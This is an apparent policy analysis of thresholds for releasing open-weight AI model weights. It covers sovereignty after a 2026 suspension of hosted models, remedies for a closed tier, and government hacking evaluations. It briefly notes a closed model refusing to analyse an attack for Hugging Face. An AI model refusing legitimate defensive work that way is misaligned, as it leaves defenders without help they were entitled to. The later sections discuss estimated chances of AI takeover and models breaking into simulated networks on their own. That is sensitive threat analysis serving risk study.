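A US export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which showed foreign governments how quickly they could lose access to a hosted model. The models stayed offline for almost three weeks, disrupting organisations that used them, according to *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* by Engine, an American start-up advocacy group. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI was persuaded to withhold a release in the same period, and concludes that people outside Europe can grant or withdraw Europe's access to frontier models.

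Mozilla's president, Surman (2026), similarly wrote in *Mozilla President* that the suspension had unnerved governments and companies around the world, and he called for a coalition of "middle powers" to build on open source. Canada has prioritised open-source AI in its national strategy, and the EU has promised to support open alternatives and favour them in public purchasing.

Published weights cannot be recalled, which makes a dangerous release so serious but also protects a country from this kind of interruption. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it through a trade war, but it still depends on someone to publish the next version. The Centre for Future Generations warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another, and Europe is poorly placed to train its own, with 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity against about 75% in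 the United States. Dependence on China is already substantial. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year.

Under conditional openness, these countries could still use every model published below the threshold. Whether that is enough depends on what they want AI for. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, distinguishes uses that need a frontier model from those for which a "good enough" model will do, and notes that national strategies often leave this unresolved. A tax office that answers letters in a regional language probably needs only a "good enough" model. An agency that defends a power grid may need a model as good as the attackers have. The software company SoftwareSeni claims in *Inside Project Glasswing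 and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* that Glasswing left out the EU's cybersecurity agency at its launch. A company blog is not strong evidence, but if the claim is true, it is a good example of the problem.

The Stanford memo also identifies a political obstacle. In many countries, the sovereignty debate is about dependence and market concentration, and large-scale AI risks seem remote. Foreign reactions to the June suspension mostly concerned America's "kill switch", even though the episode had also drawn attention to dangerous capabilities. People abroad may therefore see a threshold that Washington justifies by the risk of catastrophe as another way to control supply. The threshold would be easier to accept if other governments had helped set it and it applied equally to American companies.

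### Measures that could make up for a closed tier

A government that keeps the most capable weights closed could reduce the cost to competition in several ways.

| Measure | Harm it repairs | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discriminatory hosted access | A provider favours its own products or cuts off a rival | Every customer may still pay a high price |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Users can't adapt the model | They can't move the adapted model elsewhere |
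| Researcher access | Outsiders can't study the model | Businesses gain no new supplier |
| Public models | Private companies control the whole frontier | The public developer must also keep dangerous weights closed |
| Delayed release | Others never get the weights | The developer keeps its advantage while the model is new |
| Antitrust remedies | Companies collude or exclude rivals unlawfully | A company may keep power it gained lawfully |

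Requiring non-discriminatory access would most directly address the start-ups' fear. According to Brookings' March commentary, existing American antitrust law would probably do little about providers that compete with their customers. The commentary suggests banning unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar situations. Under such a ban, if Anthropic let its own coding product use a new model, it would have to offer a competing coding product similar terms. The difficult cases would involve safety. A provider might refuse a small security firm because it can't verify the firm's staff, or because the firm threatens its own security business, and an outsider couldn't tell which was the real reason. The rule would need published criteria and a way to appeal to someone outside the company. Even then, a provider could comply by charging everyone the same very high price.

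Hosted fine-tuning would let a hospital adapt a closed model to its records, or a security firm adapt one to its tools. But the more a customer invests in its version, the more it would lose by leaving, because the fine-tuned weights stay on the provider's servers. A right to export the training data and test results would reduce this lock-in by letting the customer use them to adapt another model. The customer would still have to pay to repeat the fine-tuning, and a weaker model might not learn the task as well.

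Researchers have a separate concern about losing access to model weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". For models above the threshold, the Centre for Future Generations proposes letting verified researchers either download the weights, as they do sensitive medical data from UK Biobank, or work with the model in a secure environment without receiving a copy. The secure environment is safer, because one careless or dishonest researcher could leak downloaded weights. But whoever runs it decides which experiments to allow, so the model's developer should not make that decision alone.

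A public model would change who controls the frontier. Konwinski proposes a research commons, shared by universities, industry and public-interest groups, with enough computing power to work at the frontier. If it succeeded, governments and scientists would have a supplier that did not compete with them. Stanford HAI's *Open weight models aren't enough* goes further and calls for truly open-source models for science and society. For models below the threshold, a public developer could publish everything, but it would have to restrict those above it just as a private developer would, because public funding does not make a dangerous model safer. The main difficulty would be paying for frontier training runs year after year.

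A delayed release would give everyone the weights after, say, 12 months. This would stop a company from keeping a model to itself forever and would help universities and small businesses that don't need the newest version. It would do little for direct rivals if the developer replaces its best model every few months, because the published one would always be out of date. A fixed delay also conflicts with a threshold based on danger, since a model that could help make a biological weapon doesn't become safe on a particular date. The weights would have to stay closed until defences had improved, which makes a promise of later release much less useful to competitors.

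Antitrust enforcement works best against specific arrangements. Singh suggests that the companies in Glasswing ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The review could limit what information partners exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they use the model for. It can be quick, as it was for medical suppliers that cooperated during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a company does not break the law just by having the best model and charging a lot for it, so such a review would not lower frontier prices.

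None of these measures gives a foreign government a frontier model that Washington can't switch off. The closest substitute in the Stanford memo is a deal in which the United States guarantees access in return for safety and security commitments. According to the memo, few governments are likely to trust that guarantee, particularly after June. Countries such as India and Brazil could use their leverage to enforce the deal, because the United States wants Indian data and Brazilian energy. A country with nothing comparable to offer would have little way to enforce it, so it has good reason to keep downloading the best open-weight models it can get, wherever they come from.

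## What happens to the line as capabilities rise

Countries and companies that depend on open-weight models want each new one to be better than the last, and developers release better ones every few months. If the release threshold stays fixed, the models people may download fall further behind those they can use only through a paid service. If the threshold rises to match the best open-weight model, it eventually permits capabilities that nobody would have approved in one step.

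### The widening gap under a fixed threshold

Once open-weight models reach a fixed threshold, they have to stop there while closed models go on improving. METR's work gives a rough idea of how quickly the two would separate. It measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate:

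gap in task length = 2^(months behind ÷ 3.6)

A model six months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long. If open models stopped improving for a year, closed models' lead in task length would grow tenfold. Open models that were six months behind when they reached the threshold would then be 18 months behind, and closed models would handle tasks about 32 times as long.

The same threshold would have seemed much milder when progress was slower. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, METR used to estimate a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, a year's freeze opens only about a threefold gap. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure still amounts to a tenfold increase each year.

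These numbers are disputed as a measure of real work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, which would put the effect of a year's freeze at a factor of 8 to 13. The task lengths were much less certain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR measures performance on benchmarks and that real work is messier. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates derived from METR's measure were 33 times the task length OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. A business using a frozen open model might therefore fall behind by less than a factor of ten in a year.

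The length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A model that can complete software tasks ten times as long is not ten times as likely to help someone start an epidemic. A threshold for a dangerous capability restricts only that capability and the abilities closely tied to it. With filtered training data, open models might stay below a biology threshold and still improve at almost everything else, but a hacking threshold would also limit how good they could become at ordinary programming.

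The widening gap also makes a fixed threshold harder to keep. Few businesses will complain about a rule that denies them a slightly better model. If the gap reaches a factor of 30, many will want officials to raise the threshold, whether or not the models above it have become safer to publish.

### The upward drift of a reference threshold

A reference threshold avoids the freeze because it rises whenever the best open-weight model improves. If a rule lets developers publish any model that scores up to 5% above the best open-weight one, each release that scores higher becomes the new baseline. Ten releases that each use the full allowance raise the baseline by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). If the best open-weight model starts at 60 and experts consider 75 dangerous, the fifth of these releases exceeds that level with a score of 76.6.

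A rule that permits only models weaker than the best open one, as DeepSeek's lowest tier does, can't raise the baseline by itself. The baseline rises when developers release stronger models, either after a further review or without following the rule.

One way to stop the drift is to limit cumulative risk, which DeepSeek records for each harm but does not cap. If the total increase since a chosen date could not exceed 25%, the four releases up to 72.9 would pass and the fifth would fail. But 25% above 60 is 75, so this limit is a fixed threshold expressed as a percentage. It also rewards developers for releasing early, because the first four use up the allowance and the fifth has to keep its model closed even though it would add no more risk than each of theirs did.

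Freezing the baseline at a date has a similar effect. With a baseline frozen at 60 and a 5% allowance, no developer could ever publish a model that scored above 63. That becomes hard to justify once people can already download a model that scores 70. Officials could instead update the baseline once a year, after checking whether the previous year's releases had caused harm. With ten releases in a year, the best open score could then rise by 5% in total, instead of the 63% possible if the baseline moved after every release. Without the check, a yearly update would only slow the drift.

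The most workable combination is a reference test with a fixed ceiling. Below the ceiling, the comparison with existing models determines how much testing a candidate needs. A candidate above the ceiling may not be released, however small its advance over existing models. The framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI works roughly this way, since it suspends any release that crosses a red line. The combination limits testing for models that add little and stops a series of small advances from reaching a dangerous level. Someone must still decide what to do when a developer elsewhere publishes a model above the ceiling.

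### How far open models trail closed ones

How soon either problem appears depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated this lag several times and collects the results in *Open-weight models*. British and American government testers have made their own comparisons. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a longer lag on extended simulated attacks than on short, self-contained hacking tasks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* found that an open-weight model published in November performed about as well as a closed one from June.

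| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 |

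The figures for CAISI and for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from comparing release dates. Together, the estimates suggest that open models lag the frontier by roughly half a year in hacking, with no clear trend during 2026. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Even if open models stay five months behind, they can become much more dangerous as frontier models do.

Public tests may make the gap look too small. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

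General rankings are an even worse guide to danger. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI's model, announced in October 2026, overtook OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But GPT-6 Astra was better at hacking. It had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not. Under a reference threshold based on the general index, the open model would have counted as the more dangerous of the two.

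### From first success to routine

AISI's hacking tests during 2026 give the clearest record of how quickly a dangerous capability can spread. One test, The Last Ones, requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had completed it before April 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

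AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and that four publicly released closed models had also completed the attack by then. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, less than 16 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

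An attacker whose attempts succeed one time in ten can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, 22 of them would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens, which AISI estimated would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models they resembled. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert defenders, which The Last Ones doesn't have.

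Kimi K3 remained well behind the frontier in other respects. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws. An open model can therefore reach a milestone early and still need months to reach it reliably or to learn a related skill.

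By then, frontier models had become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version, and better evidence of what a comparable open-weight model would allow.

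If the lag stays at about five months, an open-weight model might reach that level around spring 2027. Moonshot tried to slow this down with K3.1 Pro by removing hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model still matched the best closed models from June in AISI's tests. It might have done better without the filtering, but the result fits the view that filtering protects less against hacking than against biological misuse.

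Rapid progress also means that the tests behind a fixed threshold soon become too easy. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all the longest tasks in the set, so AISI could no longer measure the limit of their ability. A rule based on a score on one test will need a harder test within a year or so, and a way to decide which score on it represents the same danger.

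### What defenders can do with the time

The best argument for restricting weights even when an equivalent open model is on its way is the lag of about five months. Defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can run a comparable one without safeguards. AISI calls this "preparation time". The delay is useful only if several conditions hold.

- Defenders need access. A hospital gains nothing from a closed model it cannot use, or one that refuses to analyse an attack, as happened to Hugging Face.
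- Attackers must not have the same capability already. If they can get it by stealing the weights or by defeating the hosted model's safeguards, the period of preparation is also a period of attack.
- The fixes have to reach users before the open model does.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose defenders take two months to find the flaws in a system, one month to repair them and three months to get customers to install the repairs, for a total of six months. If an open model catches up in five months, the slowest customers are exposed for one month. They would be protected if they installed the repairs a month sooner or if the open model took a month longer to catch up.

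Publishing a fix can even help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders therefore need to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and installing it, which access to a better model doesn't do by itself. A critic of open release told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. After the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

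When one developer withholds a model's weights, the delay lasts only until another developer publishes weights of similar ability. This delay is often shorter than the lag between open and closed models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the stronger Kimi K3 was due as an open-weight model by the end of July. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, defenders would have gained less than two months. Withholding weights gives defenders more time when the model is far ahead of other open models, or when rivals also show restraint.

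A temporary restriction with a planned release can make sense for a model that could help hackers, since five months is enough to repair many software flaws. A few months would change little for a model that would help someone cause a pandemic, so its weights should stay closed until there is evidence that defences have improved.

### Moving the threshold when defences improve

That evidence could justify raising a fixed threshold, which would let open models advance without the drift of a reference rule. The simplest way to allow for such increases is to define the threshold by the outcome of an attack instead of by a score. For example, a developer might withhold a model if, with its safeguards off, it broke into more than 5% of simulated networks defended like a typical hospital's. If hospitals improved their security, officials would update the simulation, and some models that had exceeded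 the 5% limit would fall below it.

The same rule could also tighten. Zero Energy was better defended than The Last Ones, but the newest models still got through. Better security therefore doesn't guarantee a higher threshold if models improve faster. A simulation would have to copy the defences hospitals actually have, including machines that nobody has updated. Otherwise, officials could loosen the rule by publishing good security advice that few people follow.

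In biology, a law requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders and check their customers' identity might allow a higher threshold. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, thinks that serious screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs copy known weapons. It would do less against models that help experts design new ones. An unchanged model could also become more dangerous as scientists publish information about more dangerous viruses. The threshold might then have to come down, though this would affect only future releases.

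### The case for tolerating some dangerous releases

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also makes an unusual argument about where the threshold should be, focusing on open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had just flagged Claude Opus 4 for this risk, and Greenblatt thought other companies had such models or soon would. He estimated that publishing their weights would kill perhaps 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had the ability.

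Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and thinks the releases would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the full 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of a worse pandemic. The estimate depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists have at least some competence. One widely reported attack could also inspire others, as mass shootings do.

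A commenter on the post estimated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics already cause an average of about 2.4 million deaths a year, so the extra deaths would add about 4%. Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of pandemics, which puts the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The economic benefits of open weights over hosted access are probably smaller, so on this comparison alone the models should stay closed.

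Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh the harms, because release may help reduce a larger danger from later AI systems. Greenblatt estimates a roughly 30% chance that AI takes control from humanity, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from this and other causes. Open weights let researchers outside the companies fine-tune models freely, study them without refusals and examine their internal workings, which may help prevent such a takeover. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

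This consideration dominates because twenty per cent of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people. A year of releases would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced that toll by about one part in 16,000. No study could detect an effect that small, so the argument depends on a judgement about whether open weights reduce the risk of takeover at all. Greenblatt acknowledges that they could also increase it by helping outsiders build more powerful models. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely, or that governments and companies will handle it well, has little reason to accept the deaths.

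Greenblatt doesn't campaign for these releases, and describes them as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. A company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. Greenblatt advises only that the people most worried about takeover not campaign against publishing models at this level. Greenblatt also wants companies to test for the danger and filter virology data out of training, which might cut the risk to a half or a third.

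Two conditions in Greenblatt's analysis weaken the case for release at the end of 2026. Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful once models significantly accelerate AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. METR's October estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is a broader measure and covers a closed developer's work, but it suggests that the frontier is at or near the point where Greenblatt would stop supporting release. Open models may not be far behind. Greenblatt also says that open weights would have much smaller benefits if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, which conditional openness can include.

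### Developers who do not join

Any rule about releases has to account for developers who ignore it. If ten developers could build a model above the ceiling, and each independently had a 5% chance of publishing one in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 40%. Under a reference threshold, that one release raises the baseline for everyone. Under a fixed threshold, the other nine must still keep their models closed and lose customers to the developer that published, even though keeping those models closed now protects the public much less.

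If a developer publishes the weights of a model above the threshold, a quick review of the restriction would be better than lifting it automatically or refusing to reconsider it. Lifting it automatically would let the least careful developer set the rule, but a restriction that attackers can easily avoid mostly harms legitimate users. After the review, officials could let other developers publish models that are clearly weaker than the released one, no cheaper to run and no better at any stage of an attack. They could keep the restriction for all other models and give defenders immediate access to the strongest closed ones.

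The talks that the United States and China began in September 2026 could reduce the number of developers outside the rule. American companies have most of the strongest closed models and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open ones, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the companies able to raise the baseline. It would not need to cover every weak model, and it could let each country decide what its companies may sell through hosted access.

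A modest agreement could begin with shared testing and advance notice. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, four days before the weights were due to be released. Foreign governments had tested the hosted model, but they had no agreed way to ask for a delay. A rule requiring, say, 30 days' notice of any release near an agreed ceiling would give both countries time to test the model and warn defenders. China's draft export controls would require developers to notify the government before publishing a leading model, so Beijing could use that procedure to hold back a release.

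Agreeing on the ceiling would be harder. A low one would favour American companies that sell hosted access, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that this was its purpose. China gains users and influence from open models and would want something in return for restricting them, perhaps better access to chips or to closed models. A limit on hacking capability would be especially awkward to negotiate because both governments want that capability. A limit on models that help people make biological weapons looks more achievable, since neither country could expect to keep a pandemic out.

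Compliance would be easier to check than in many arms agreements in one respect, because each government could download the other country's published models and test them with their safeguards off. But by the time either government found a violation that way, anyone else could have downloaded the model too.
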